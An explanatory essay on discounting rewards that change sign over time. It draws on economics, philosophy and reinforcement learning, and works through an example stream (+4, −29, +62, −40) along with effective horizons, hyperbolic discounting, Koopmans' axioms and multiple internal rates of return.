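# Discounting and rewards that change sign over time: which future reward should an agent maximise?

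## What is the problem when an action pays at one time and costs at another?

An intertemporal choice is a decision whose good and bad effects arrive at different times, such as saving for a pension, taking out a loan or building a sea wall. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) points out that such choices affect people's health, wealth and happiness, and perhaps also the prosperity of nations. Economists have studied them since the nineteenth century. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from numerical rewards, face the same problem when they decide what the program should maximise. Both fields usually handle it by discounting, which means counting a reward for less the later it comes and then adding everything up. In both, the "agent" is whoever or whatever makes the choice,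 such as a patient, a government or a program.

Many familiar actions make things worse now and better later, or the reverse. Others alternate between the two. Doctors sometimes treat tennis elbow, a painful condition of the tendons at the outer elbow, by injecting a corticosteroid, a drug that reduces inflammation. Olaussen, Holmedal and colleagues (2015), in *Corticosteroid or placebo injection combined with deep transverse friction massage, Mills manipulation*, randomly assigned 177 Norwegian patients to physiotherapy with two steroid injections, the same physiotherapy with placebo injections, or a wait-and-see group. They counted a treatment as a success if the patient reported being much better or completely recovered. At six weeks the success rate was 59% with the steroid and 15% with waiting. At 12 weeks it was 42% against 48%, at 26 weeks 42% against 67%, and after a year 75% against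 78%.

Only the gaps at six and 26 weeks were statistically significant. The physiotherapy probably does not explain the swing, since the placebo group improved at much the same pace as the patients who waited. However, the two injection groups did not differ significantly from each other at any date. A doctor who checks at six weeks will think the injection a success and one who checks at 26 weeks will think it a mistake, but the patient lives through all 52 weeks. Olaussen and colleagues concluded that the injection might suit a patient who needs quick relief, but that the later worsening makes it hard to recommend.

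### A stream that changes sign three times

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can either act or refrain. Each option yields a reward stream, a list of its payoffs, positive or negative, in each period from period 0. The difference stream is the payoffs of acting minus those of refraining, here (+4, −29, +62, −40). For instance, if refraining would bring 10 in every period, acting would bring 14, −19, 72 and −30 in the first four. After period 3 the two options have equal payoffs. The agent knows all these numbers in advance, so the example involves no uncertainty about the future.

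The agent's horizon is the number of periods whose rewards it counts, starting with period 0. The running totals of the difference stream are 4, −25, 37 and −3, so the agent accepts with a horizon of one or three and refuses with a horizon of two or four. Looking further ahead does not bring it steadily closer to the choice it would make if it counted all four periods. The total is highest at a horizon of three, but counting the one remaining period reverses the choice.

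Part of the trouble might seem to lie in the sharp cut-off, which counts period 2 in full and period 3 not at all. Exponential discounting replaces the cut-off with a gradual decline. The agent picks a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t periods away by γ to the power t. The sum of the weighted rewards is the stream's present value, which here is

PV(γ) = 4 − 29γ + 62γ² − 40γ³.

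| How the agent counts | Sum | Value of acting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 1 period | 4 | +4 | accept |
| Horizon of 2 periods | 4 − 29 | −25 | refuse |
| Horizon of 3 periods | 4 − 29 + 62 | +37 | accept |
| Horizon of 4 periods | 4 − 29 + 62 − 40 | −3 | refuse |
| γ = 0.1 | 4 − 2.9 + 0.62 − 0.04 | +1.68 | accept |
| γ = 0.4 | 4 − 11.6 + 9.92 − 2.56 | −0.24 | refuse |
| γ = 0.7 | 4 − 20.3 + 30.38 − 13.72 | +0.36 | accept |
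| γ = 0.9 | 4 − 26.1 + 50.22 − 29.16 | −1.04 | refuse |

Discounting has made the stakes look smaller, since the large gain and the large loss now partly cancel at every discount factor γ. But as γ rises, the agent still alternates between accepting and refusing the four-period stream, and its decision reverses at three values of γ that depend on the rewards in the stream. Making the agent more patient can therefore change its decision in either direction. The usual account of patience doesn't cover this case. Teaching notes from Dublin City University describe γ as the adjustable parameter that makes an agent more or less willing to take a short-term loss for a long-term gain. That is accurate for a stream of −29 followed by +62, which the agent refuses when γ is below about 0.47 and accepts when it is above.

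### One number from the whole stream

Formal theories of choice compute one number from the whole stream of rewards and rank options by that number. An agent that instead cared only about period 2 would accept the example for the sake of the 62. It would also accept if the loss in period 3 were 40,000, which hardly anyone would defend. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the number computed from the whole stream the return, "some specific function of the reward sequence", and the open question is which function to use.

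In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the three candidates that have received most attention: the total reward up to a horizon, the discounted sum, and the long-run average, which is the reward per period over an unlimited future. Nothing that happens in a finite time affects the long-run average. For the four-period stream it is zero, so it gives no reason to accept or refuse. The total is the easiest to understand, but Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that the designer often does not know how long the agent will run, and that the total is the same whether the high rewards come early or late.

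Kaelbling and colleagues also built a small example in which the agent chooses once among three paths and each candidate recommends a different one. Their figures fit rewards of 2 per step after a delay of two steps on the first path, 10 per step after five steps on the second, and 11 per step after six steps on the third.

| Objective | Path paying 2 | Path paying 10 | Path paying 11 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
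| Total over 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | path paying 2 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | path paying 10 |
| Long-run average | 2 | 10 | 11 | path paying 11 |

No reward here is negative, so the choice of objective can matter even when nothing changes sign. With the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40), choosing an objective may not be enough to settle which action to take, because two agents that both maximise a discounted sum can disagree, and a third, more patient than either, can agree with the less patient of the two. The range of objectives has changed little since. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists finite-horizon, discounted and average-reward problems, together with episodic problems, which run until the agent reaches some final state.

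### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

Economists usually state impatience as an interest rate. The discount rate r is related to the discount factor γ by γ = 1/(1 + r), as in the lecture slides *The Discounted Utility (DU) Model*. A factor of 0.9 is a rate of about 11% per period, and a factor of 0.4 is a rate of 150%. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, like some other writing on reinforcement learning, uses "discount rate" for γ itself. A high discount rate in that sense means patience, while to an economist it means impatience. The economists' usage is less confusing.

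The formula goes back to a 1937 article by the economist Paul Samuelson. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure how much utility a person gets from income. He imagined the person spreading an income over time, so he needed a rule to make utilities at different dates comparable. If Fievet is right, exponential discounting entered modern economics as a step in a measurement procedure, not as an answer to how much the future ought to count.

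An agent with discount factor γ assigns a present value of 1/(1 − γ) to a reward of 1 in every period forever. Without discounting, 1/(1 − γ) periods of the same reward would have the same value, so 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks.

| γ | Discount rate per period | Effective horizon | Periods holding half the weight | Periods holding 99% of the weight | Weight beyond the effective horizon |
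|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 7 | 44 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 69 | 459 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 37% |

The last column follows from how the total weight on a constant stream is divided. The nearest m periods carry a share of 1 − γ^m, which leaves γ^m for all later periods. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) applies the same formula to weights running backwards over past rewards. When m equals the "horizon", 1/(1 − γ), the share beyond it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as γ approaches 1.

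This is probably why "effective horizon" has no single meaning. Hutter uses it for the half-weight point and calls 1/(1 − γ) the quasi-horizon. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it is the span that holds all but some chosen fraction of the weight. According to *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), the agent neglects rewards "far beyond" the effective horizon. The word "far" is needed because, although less than 1% of the weight remains at five times that distance, a large enough loss at twice the distance can still decide the agent's choice. With γ = 0.99, a reward 200 periods away counts for about 13% of its value, so a loss of 100 at that date outweighs a gain of 13 today.

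The effective horizon is also a better guide than γ to how much two agents differ. Discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 look nearly the same, but they correspond to horizons of about 33, 50 and 100 periods. For this reason, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the effective horizon instead of γ in a formula for how many training steps a learning program took to move from one behaviour to another. The formula is linear in the horizon and one other setting, and it accounted for over 99% of the variation.

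These horizons are in periods, and a period can be any length, so we need to know both the discount factor and the length of a period to work out how far ahead an agent looks in time. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026), a study of learned control for a simulated engine, one controller made a decision every 10 units of time and had γ = 0.9, which gave it an effective horizon of 10 decisions, or 100 units. A controller that made a decision every unit would need γ = 0.99 to look equally far ahead.

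### States, actions and policies

The agent in the four-period example chooses once. In most real problems a new choice comes up every period, and the standard model for these is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. Anything in the past that still matters must be part of the current state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each available action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a battery-powered robot that collects empty cans. Each can gives a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery, and if the battery runs out during a search, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A policy of always searching and a policy of recharging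 whenever the battery is low produce different streams of expected rewards, so choosing between policies means comparing streams, as in the four-period example.

### Varying rewards and varying weights

The phrase "it depends on when you ask" can describe two situations. In one, the rewards vary over time but the agent's way of weighting them stays the same. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is already committed to the stream. At period 1, the rewards still to come are worth −29 + 55.8 − 32.4 = −5.6. At period 2 they are worth +26, and at period 3 they are worth −40. An observer might think the agent is fickle, but its discount factor has been 0.9 throughout. Rewards can also vary without any change in the rules of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the probabilities of rewards and of moves between states stay fixed over time, and the rewards still go up and down as the agent passes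 from state to state.

In the other situation, the weights vary. Suppose someone offers the agent the same stream of rewards on Monday and again on Tuesday, to start on the day it accepts. On Monday the agent uses γ = 0.7 and calculates a gain of 0.36. On Tuesday it uses γ = 0.9 and calculates a loss of 1.04 for the same offer.

Even when an agent keeps a single discount function (its rule for weighting a reward by its delay), the balance between two dates can shift. Hutter distinguishes sliding weights, which depend on how far off a reward is now, from weights fixed to dates, which give the reward of period 3 the same weight whenever the agent considers it. With exponential discounting the difference has no effect on choices, because each further period of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor γ, but with other sliding weights it can have a large effect. If a reward t periods away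 has weight 1/(1 + t), then at period 0 the weight on period 3 is three quarters of the weight on period 2. By period 2 it is only half, so the loss of 40 in period 3 counts for less relative to the gain of 62 in period 2.

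## Why should a later reward count for less?

An agent with γ = 0.7 accepts the stream (+4, −29, +62, −40) and an agent with γ = 0.9 refuses it, so an agent that discounts needs a reason for the weights it uses. People offer four reasons and often confuse them. The agent may not survive to collect a later reward, or the reward may disappear first. Resources the agent has now can earn a return while it waits. An endless stream may have an infinite sum unless the later terms shrink. Finally, the agent may care less about a benefit only because it comes later, which is called pure time preference.

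Pure time preference is the only one of the four reasons that treats delay itself as grounds for caring less about a reward. Risk, returns and rising income usually accompany delay. Rising income matters because people who will be richer later will gain less from an extra unit of money, and the Ramsey formula for public discount rates has a separate term for this. An agent whose forecasts get worse the further ahead it looks may also act as if it discounted, without caring any less about the future.

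### The chance of not collecting

*Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) describes a blackbird that waits by a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat them all. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they have not arrived yet. If this rate is constant, the bird should value the berries as though it discounted at that rate.

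The same argument works in separate periods. Suppose that after each period the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. The agent receives the reward of period t only if the process continues t times, which has probability γ^t. The expected total is therefore the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, which is the formula for present value. An agent that cares equally about every period but faces this risk makes the same choices as one that discounts. The process lasts 1/(1 − γ) periods on average, which is the effective horizon.

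With γ = 0.9, the four-period stream has these possible outcomes:

| Process stops after | Probability | Total received | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 0.1 | +4 | +0.40 |
| Period 1 | 0.09 | −25 | −2.25 |
| Period 2 | 0.081 | +37 | +3.00 |
| Period 3 or later | 0.729 | −3 | −2.19 |
| Any period | 1 | | −1.04 |

The present value is an average of the totals for horizons of one, two, three and four periods. With γ = 0.7, the process is nearly twice as likely to stop just after the gain of 62 as with γ = 0.9, and less than half as likely to reach the loss of 40, so the average rises to +0.36. On this reading, the two agents may be equally patient. They disagree about how long the process will last, and evidence could settle that disagreement.

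Often the agent does not know the risk. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that this changes the shape of the weights. Let λ be a constant but unknown hazard rate. If the agent knew λ, it would give a reward at time t the weight e^(−λt), the continuous form of exponential discounting. Since it does not, it averages this weight over all values of λ, according to how likely it thinks each one is. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the equations for an exponential prior, in which λ has probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k) and average value k:

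weight at t = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

Integrating over all λ from zero up gives the hyperbolic weight. With a known hazard of 0.1 per period, a reward 50 periods away has a weight of 0.7%. With an unknown hazard that averages 0.1, it has a weight of 17%, because the hazard may turn out to be very low. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains the idea with a deal that might fall through. If the deal has not fallen through after 80 months, the hazard is probably low, so the deal will probably last to 100 months.

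Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. Story and colleagues cite experiments in which people's subjective probability of receiving a delayed reward fell hyperbolically with the delay. People whose estimates fell faster also tended to discount more, although this correlation does not show that the belief causes the discounting.

Sozou's model gives an agent hyperbolic weights, but it does not explain why people who plan to wait so often give in when the smaller reward gets close. An agent that survives to time s multiplies the weights of all later dates by the same factor, 1 + ks, so its ranking of two rewards at fixed dates does not change. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the agent even becomes more willing to wait as time passes.

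### Returns and endless sums

If money earns 5% a year, 100 now becomes 105 next year, so an agent should be indifferent between 100 now and 105 then. If the agent reinvests the interest, its money grows exponentially, and the weights on later rewards are exponential too. Story and colleagues point out that simple interest, which the agent does not reinvest, gives hyperbolic weights instead. At interest rate k, an investment of r grows to r(1 + kd) after a delay d, so each unit received then is worth 1/(1 + kd) now. But an agent that can withdraw its money and reinvest all of it earns more, because the interest compounds, so exponential weights are more natural for money.

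Waiting can also cost the agent income from other work. Story and colleagues imagine a lawyer who charges by the hour and must choose between a quick sandwich and a long queue for a better lunch. Queuing costs the lawyer fees on a weekday but not at the weekend. The lunch is equally late on both days, so the lost fees are what make the weekday wait more expensive. An agent could include the lost fees in the reward stream instead of the discount function, but it should not do both, because that would count them twice.

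These arguments apply to resources that the agent can invest or use while it waits. A person can't invest a pleasant afternoon to get a longer one next year.

A more technical argument for discounting is that it can make endless sums finite. Without discounting, a reward of 1 in every period forever and a reward of 2 in every period forever both have an infinite total, so the totals do not show that the second is better. With any constant γ below 1, both totals are finite and the second is larger. But this does not tell us which γ to use, and it gives no reason to discount the four-period stream, whose total is finite anyway. An agent could also give full weight to the first thousand periods, start discounting after that, and still have finite totals. Some discount functions do not solve the problem, since a constant reward weighted by 1/(1 + kt) still has an infinite sum.

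### From Samuelson's formula to Koopmans' axioms

In Paul Samuelson's 1937 model, a person chooses how to spread an income over a period to maximise a total. Spending at rate x at time t adds U(x)e^(−πt) to that total, where U is the utility of spending and π is a constant discount rate. Fievet explains that tastes and prices stay constant in the model, so that an observer who knew π and the interest rate could infer U from the spending.

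According to Fievet, Samuelson found it implausible that people have the mental abilities his measurement required. He also noted that his equations hold only for someone who decides at the start how to spend over the whole period. Robert Strotz later asked whether such a person would keep to the plan. Samuelson also did not think that people ought to discount in this way. The philosopher Craig Callender's preprint *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* quotes Samuelson's remark that the idea of such work influencing ethical judgments of policy "deserves the impatience of modern economists".

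Tjalling Koopmans gave discounting a more ambitious foundation. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he listed conditions on the ranking of endless streams of consumption, none of which mentions impatience, and asked what followed from them. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains five postulates, each of which excludes some way of ranking streams:

| Postulate | What it requires | Example of what it rules out |
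|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A small enough change to a stream changes its value only slightly | A large bonus for streams that never fall below some level |
| Sensitivity | A change in the first period alone can change a stream's value | Ranking by long-run average reward |
| Non-complementarity | The ranking of first-period rewards does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows does not depend on the first period | A taste for variety, such as not wanting fish two days running |
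| Stationarity | Putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change which is better | A fixed horizon, or hyperbolic weights |
| Boundedness | No stream is better than some best stream or worse than some worst one | Values that grow without limit |

The four-period stream shows why a fixed horizon fails stationarity. With a horizon of three periods, its total is 37, so the agent prefers it to getting nothing. If we put a 0 in front of both options, the stream's first three periods become 0, 4 and −29, which total −25, and the agent now prefers getting nothing, even though we made the same change to both options.

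Koopmans found that such conditions imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs". Roughly, if an improvement added the same value in every period, an endless series of improvements would push the total past any bound, so later improvements must add less. Samuelson's discounted sum also requires the assumption that the value of a stream is a sum of separate terms, one per period.

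Non-complementarity and adding up are both open to doubt. The essay *Aggregating utility across time* compares a life of eleven periods worth 1 each with a life of one period worth 10. The long life has the higher total, 11 against 10. If we move the zero point of the scale by subtracting 2 from every period, the totals become −11 and 8, and the short life ranks higher. Moving the zero can change which option ranks higher when an action changes how long the stream lasts. In the four-period example both options last equally long, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

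Koopmans' result gives anyone who accepts all its conditions a reason to discount, but it does not determine the value of γ. Agents with γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.9 both satisfy the conditions.

### The case against pure time preference

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible". Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls similarly held that a rational person cares equally about all parts of their life, and gives nothing more or less weight merely because of when it comes. Rawls allowed that a near advantage may count for more because it is more certain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that public policy should account for risk and lost returns separately, because neither tracks time closely enough for a yearly discount rate to represent both.

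The objection is clearest over long periods, because discounting compounds. At a pure time preference of 5% a year, one death today counts as much as about 130 deaths a century from now, or about 300 million deaths in 400 years. Hardly anyone would accept this as a judgment about how much those people matter. According to *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, economists were traditionally sceptical about time preference and came to treat it as important only recently.

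One reply goes back to David Hume, who held that a preference cannot be irrational on its own. Most economists follow him and criticise only inconsistent sets of preferences. This is a reasonable defence of someone who cares less about their own pleasures next year, but a much weaker one of a government that gives less weight to other people because they will live later.

Another reply is that treating all periods equally can demand enormous sacrifices. Without discounting, any loss today, however large, is worth accepting for a gain, however small, in every later period forever. With γ = 0.99, an endless gain of 1 per period that starts next period is worth 99 today, so it justifies a loss of at most 99. HET Website treats sensitivity as an ethical condition as well as a mathematical one, since it stops a planner from ignoring one generation because infinitely many others follow.

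### Can a ranking treat all periods alike?

Two conditions on the ranking of endless streams of rewards look hard to reject. Swapping the rewards of two periods should leave a stream equally good, and raising the reward in one period without lowering any other should make the stream better. Peter Diamond (1965) showed that no continuous ranking of all endless streams can meet both conditions. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity and proved that no rule that assigns a number to every stream can meet both.

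The conflict arises even if every reward is 0 or 1. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in some order, one for each period. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream that pays 1 in the periods whose fraction is below r and 0 in the others. Changing one 0 to a 1 improves this stream, so the improved stream must get a higher number, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. If s is greater than r, the stream for s pays 1 whenever the stream for r does, and in infinitely many other periods. It is therefore better than the improved stream for r, after a swap of two periods if necessary. So the gaps for different values of r never overlap, and each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. That would require at least as many fractions as real numbers, but there are fewer.

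Kenneth Arrow accepted a related argument by Koopmans, "perhaps rather reluctantly" in the words of Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018). But we can keep both conditions, including equal treatment, if we allow some pairs of streams to go unranked. For example, we might call one stream better than another when the running total of their difference stream stays positive from some period on. In the four-period example, the total stays at −3, so the agent should refuse. The rule doesn't rank two streams when the running total never stops changing sign.

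A lasting risk of extinction also removes most of the difficulty. If humanity has a constant 0.1% chance of ending in each period, a planner can use γ = 0.999 and still give equal weight to everyone who will live. The expected sums are finite if rewards are bounded. The results of Diamond and of Basu and Mitra show that perfect equality is awkward when the future is certain to be endless, so they are weak support for pure time preference in a world that may end.

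### Deriving exponential discounting from neutrality

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, starts from the opponents' own principle. Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a good or harm has no importance in itself. Callender argues that it leads to exponential discounting, and his argument uses three conditions on the choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one:

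- Stationarity: if the agent chooses today, adding the same delay to both rewards does not change its preference.
- Consistency: the preference between two rewards at fixed dates does not change as the present moves towards them.
- Invariance: moving the rewards and the moment of choice by the same amount does not change the preference.

Any two of invariance, consistency and stationarity imply the third. For example, suppose an agent prefers 120 in two weeks to 100 in one week. By invariance, a year from now it will have the same preference about rewards one and two weeks after that date. By consistency, it must already have that preference today. Adding a year to both delays therefore leaves its preference unchanged, as stationarity requires. Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that stationarity and some standard axioms yield exponential discounting.

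Callender then distinguishes two kinds of neutrality. Tensed neutrality means that whether an event is past, present or future should not matter, which he takes to imply consistency. Tenseless neutrality means that an event's calendar date should not matter, which he takes to imply invariance. He needs both for the argument, because an agent can satisfy either condition without the other. The weight 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay from now, satisfies invariance but not consistency, while arbitrary weights on calendar dates satisfy consistency but not invariance.

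Both halves of the argument have critics. Callender once preferred chocolate ice cream to coffee but no longer does, and this change hardly seems irrational. He suggests that the argument may hold only for agents with stable preferences. Calendar dates also seem to matter, since champagne is worth more on a birthday than the day after. The philosopher Katie Steele's answer, which Callender likes, is to count birthday champagne as a different and better outcome, so that the date changes the reward rather than its weight. This works, if only as bookkeeping, but it makes invariance partly a rule about how to describe rewards.

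A more serious difficulty is that the neutrality of Sidgwick and Rawls rules out more than the derivation does. An exponential discounter prefers the earlier of two equal rewards solely because of their positions in the calendar. Callender acknowledges that his conditions allow any constant discount rate, including zero, and that a stricter form of neutrality would require zero. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021), a reply to earlier work by Callender, the philosopher Preston Greene also takes zero discounting to be the neutralist's standard. The derivation therefore supports the conditional claim that if an agent discounts at all, and neither the calendar nor the passing of time changes its preferences, it should discount exponentially.

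The conditions also apply only to comparisons between single rewards. For positive rewards, weighting x by 0.9 to the power t gives the same ranking as weighting x² by 0.81 to the power t, because the second value is the square of the first and squaring positive numbers keeps their order. The choices therefore do not determine a unique γ. We still need a separate reason to add up the weighted values in a stream like (+4, −29, +62, −40).

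### Postponing harm

Discounting shrinks later losses as well as later gains. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender, 2022) describes future discounting as a preference for pleasures to come sooner and pains to come later. With γ = 0.9, the four-period stream is worth −1.04. If the loss of 40 came one period later, the stream would be worth +1.88 and the agent would accept it, although the loss would be just as large. The agent would also accept a larger loss in order to delay it, as long as the loss grew by less than about 11% per period of delay.

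Pure time preference directly supports postponing a loss, which is a large part of why its critics dislike it. The return on resources supports postponement when the loss is a bill, because at 11.1% interest an agent can set aside 29.16 now and pay 40 in period 3. For an injury or an illness, this argument works only if money can prevent or make up for the harm and someone actually sets the money aside. The need for a finite sum gives no reason to postpone a particular loss.

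The risk of not surviving is a reason to postpone a loss only if the loss would disappear too. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of preparing a tax return. Congress might repeal the tax laws, or a brother-in-law who is an accountant might do the work, so a person who puts the task off may never have to do it. An agent that may die also has reason to give less weight to its own later pains. But if it dies and leaves behind a leaking waste dump, the dump will still harm the people who live nearby.

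Some risks, such as the crows eating the berries, remove only the gains. Suppose each later gain in the four-period stream has a 0.7 chance of surviving each period, but the losses are certain. The expected value is then 4 − 29 + 30.38 − 40 = −34.62. Ordinary discounting with γ = 0.7 gives +0.36, so an agent that used it here would accept a stream it should refuse.

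## When does the discount rate decide the choice, and when does it not matter?

None of the reasons for discounting implies a single rate, so people who discount for the same reason can still disagree about how much to discount. Sometimes their disagreement doesn't affect the choice, because one option has the higher present value at every rate. Checking for this first can avoid an unnecessary argument about the rate.

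### Where the decision reverses

The present value of a stream is a polynomial in γ, with the rewards as its coefficients. For the four-period stream it factors neatly:

4 − 29γ + 62γ² − 40γ³ = 4(1 − 4γ)(1 − 2γ)(1 − 1.25γ).

All three brackets are positive when γ is small. They turn negative one at a time, as γ passes 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8, and the decision reverses each time.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate | Negative brackets | Verdict |
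|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Above 300% | 0 | accept |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100% to 300% | 1 | refuse |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 25% to 100% | 2 | accept |
| Above 0.8 | Below 25% | 3 | refuse |

Two exponential discounters disagree about this stream only if an odd number of reversal points lies between their discount factors. Agents with γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.9 disagree because the reversal point at 0.8 lies between them. Agents with γ = 0.85 and γ = 0.99 both refuse the stream, although their effective horizons are about 7 and 100 periods.

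Descartes' rule of signs puts an upper limit on the number of reversals, and using it doesn't require solving the equation. The number of positive roots of a polynomial is either equal to the number of sign changes in its coefficients or smaller by an even number. The four-period stream changes sign three times, so it has three positive roots or one. A stream of −29 followed by +62 changes sign once, so it has exactly one, at γ = 0.47. Only roots between 0 and 1 matter here, because a γ above 1 would give later rewards more weight than earlier ones. The stream (−10, +5) has its root at γ = 2, so an agent should refuse it at every non-negative discount rate.

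As γ approaches 0, only the first reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, the present value approaches the undiscounted total. In the four-period stream these are +4 and −3, so the decision must reverse an odd number of times in between. If they had the same sign, it would reverse an even number of times, possibly zero. The same root-counting applies to policies in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, so any two policies can swap ranks only finitely many times as γ rises.

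### Projects with several internal rates of return

An internal rate of return is a discount rate at which a project's present value is zero. Many businesses accept a project if its internal rate exceeds their cost of capital, which is the rate they must pay for the money they invest. This rule works for an ordinary investment, with costs first and gains later. Its rewards change sign only once, so its present value is positive at discount rates below the internal rate and negative at rates above it.

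Economists usually credit James Lorie and Leonard Savage (1955) with the best-known counterexample. A firm has an oil pump that will bring in 10,000 in two years. For 1,600 it can install a faster pump that would extract the same oil a year sooner. The difference stream is (−1,600, +10,000, −10,000). Touro's *1.32 Multiple IRRs*, a textbook chapter, uses the same numbers and gives internal rates of 25% and 400%.

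| Cost of capital | Present value of switching pumps |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1,600 |
| 10% | −774 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 100% | +900 |
| 400% | 0 |
| 500% | −211 |

At a cost of capital of 10%, both internal rates of return are higher than the cost of capital, so by the usual rule the firm should buy the faster pump, but it would lose 774 in present value by doing so. The only benefit of the faster pump is that 10,000 arrives a year earlier. At 10% this is worth 909 next year, or 826 today, which is less than the 1,600 the pump costs. At higher rates a year's delay costs more, and between 25% and 400% the faster pump is worth buying. Above 400%, the firm discounts next year's benefit so heavily that it is worth less than 1,600 today.

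The firm should calculate the present value at its own cost of capital, since picking one of the two internal rates would not fix the rule. The four-period stream has internal rates of 25%, 100% and 300%. All three exceed a 10% cost of capital, but the stream's present value at that cost of capital is −1.18.

The rule can also mislead when each project has only one internal rate. *Ranking Investment Projects* (Foster and Mitra, 2003) compares the streams (9, 4, −17) and (5, 8, −17). The first is better at every positive discount rate, because the totals are the same but 4 units arrive one period sooner. Yet its internal rate is 17%, against 21% for the second. Both projects work like loans, with money coming in first and going out later, so the internal rate is a cost of borrowing and a lower one is better.

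When the gains come first, an agent may hope to take them and stop before the losses. Foster and Mitra cite a reply by the economist Amartya Sen about the pesticide DDT. Using DDT causes the pollution, so a farmer cannot keep the larger harvest and cancel the pollution. Similarly, an agent can leave the four-period stream after period 2 with a total of 37 only if its actions up to then will not cause the loss of 40.

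Ben-Horin and Kroll (2012) argue in *The limited relevance of the multiple IRRs* that projects with several internal rates are rare, which might partly explain why businesses still use the internal-rate rule. They consider the rule simple to apply when the rewards change sign only twice. For example, if the first reward is negative and the undiscounted total is positive, the choice reverses an odd number of times as the discount rate rises, and at most twice, so it reverses exactly once. For three or more sign changes, they assume that the payoffs after period 0 do not add up to a loss, and find that several internal rates then require unrealistically large swings in the payoffs. Ng and Beruvides also found a relatively low probability of several positive internal rates when they generated cash flows with more than one sign change.

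These results are reassuring about ordinary investments, but less so about other choices. The later payoffs of the four-period stream add up to −7, so it does not meet Ben-Horin and Kroll's assumption. The difference between two projects' streams can also change sign more often than either stream does. For example, the old pump's stream never changes sign and the faster pump's changes sign once, but their difference changes sign twice.

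### Better at every discount rate

Foster and Mitra studied when one project has a higher present value than another at every positive discount rate. In one example, project A costs $10 million and returns $5 million after one year and $8 million after two. Project B costs $12 million and returns $10 million after one year and $3 million after two. At a rate of 5%, A is worth about $2 million and B about $0.25 million. Subtracting B's cash flows from A's gives (2, −5, 5) in millions of dollars. With discount factor γ, the present value of this difference is 2 − 5γ + 5γ², which never falls below 0.75. Project A is therefore better at every positive rate, even though the difference changes sign twice.

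One option cannot dominate another, meaning be better at every rate, if the difference stream has a negative first reward or a negative undiscounted total. A negative first reward would make an agent with γ close enough to 0 prefer the other option, and a negative total would do the same for an agent with γ close enough to 1. The four-period stream has a total of −3, so acting does not dominate refraining. Refraining does not dominate acting either, since reversing all the signs gives a first reward of −4. Passing both checks does not prove dominance. The stream (1, −5, 5) has a positive first reward and a positive total, but its present value at γ = 0.5 is −0.25.

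The running totals give a test that can prove it. If none of the running totals of a difference stream is negative, and at least one is positive, then its present value is positive for every γ between 0 and 1. To see why, let C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ be the running totals. Each reward after the first equals the change in the running total, so we can replace the reward in period k by Cₖ − Cₖ₋₁. Collecting the terms that contain each running total, a step known as Abel summation, gives

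PV(γ) = C₀(1 − γ) + C₁(γ − γ²) + … + Cₙ₋₁(γⁿ⁻¹ − γⁿ) + Cₙγⁿ.

Higher powers of γ are smaller, so every bracket is positive. The present value is then a sum of terms that are never negative, and at least one is positive. It is again an average of the totals at different horizons, so an option with the higher total at every horizon also has the higher present value at every discount factor.

Foster and Mitra apply the test to the projects (−2, 2, 3, 4, 3) and (−6, 3, 4, 6, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, −1, −1, −2, 1), with running totals of 4, 3, 2, 0 and 1. The first project is therefore better at every discount rate, although it pays less in three of the five periods.

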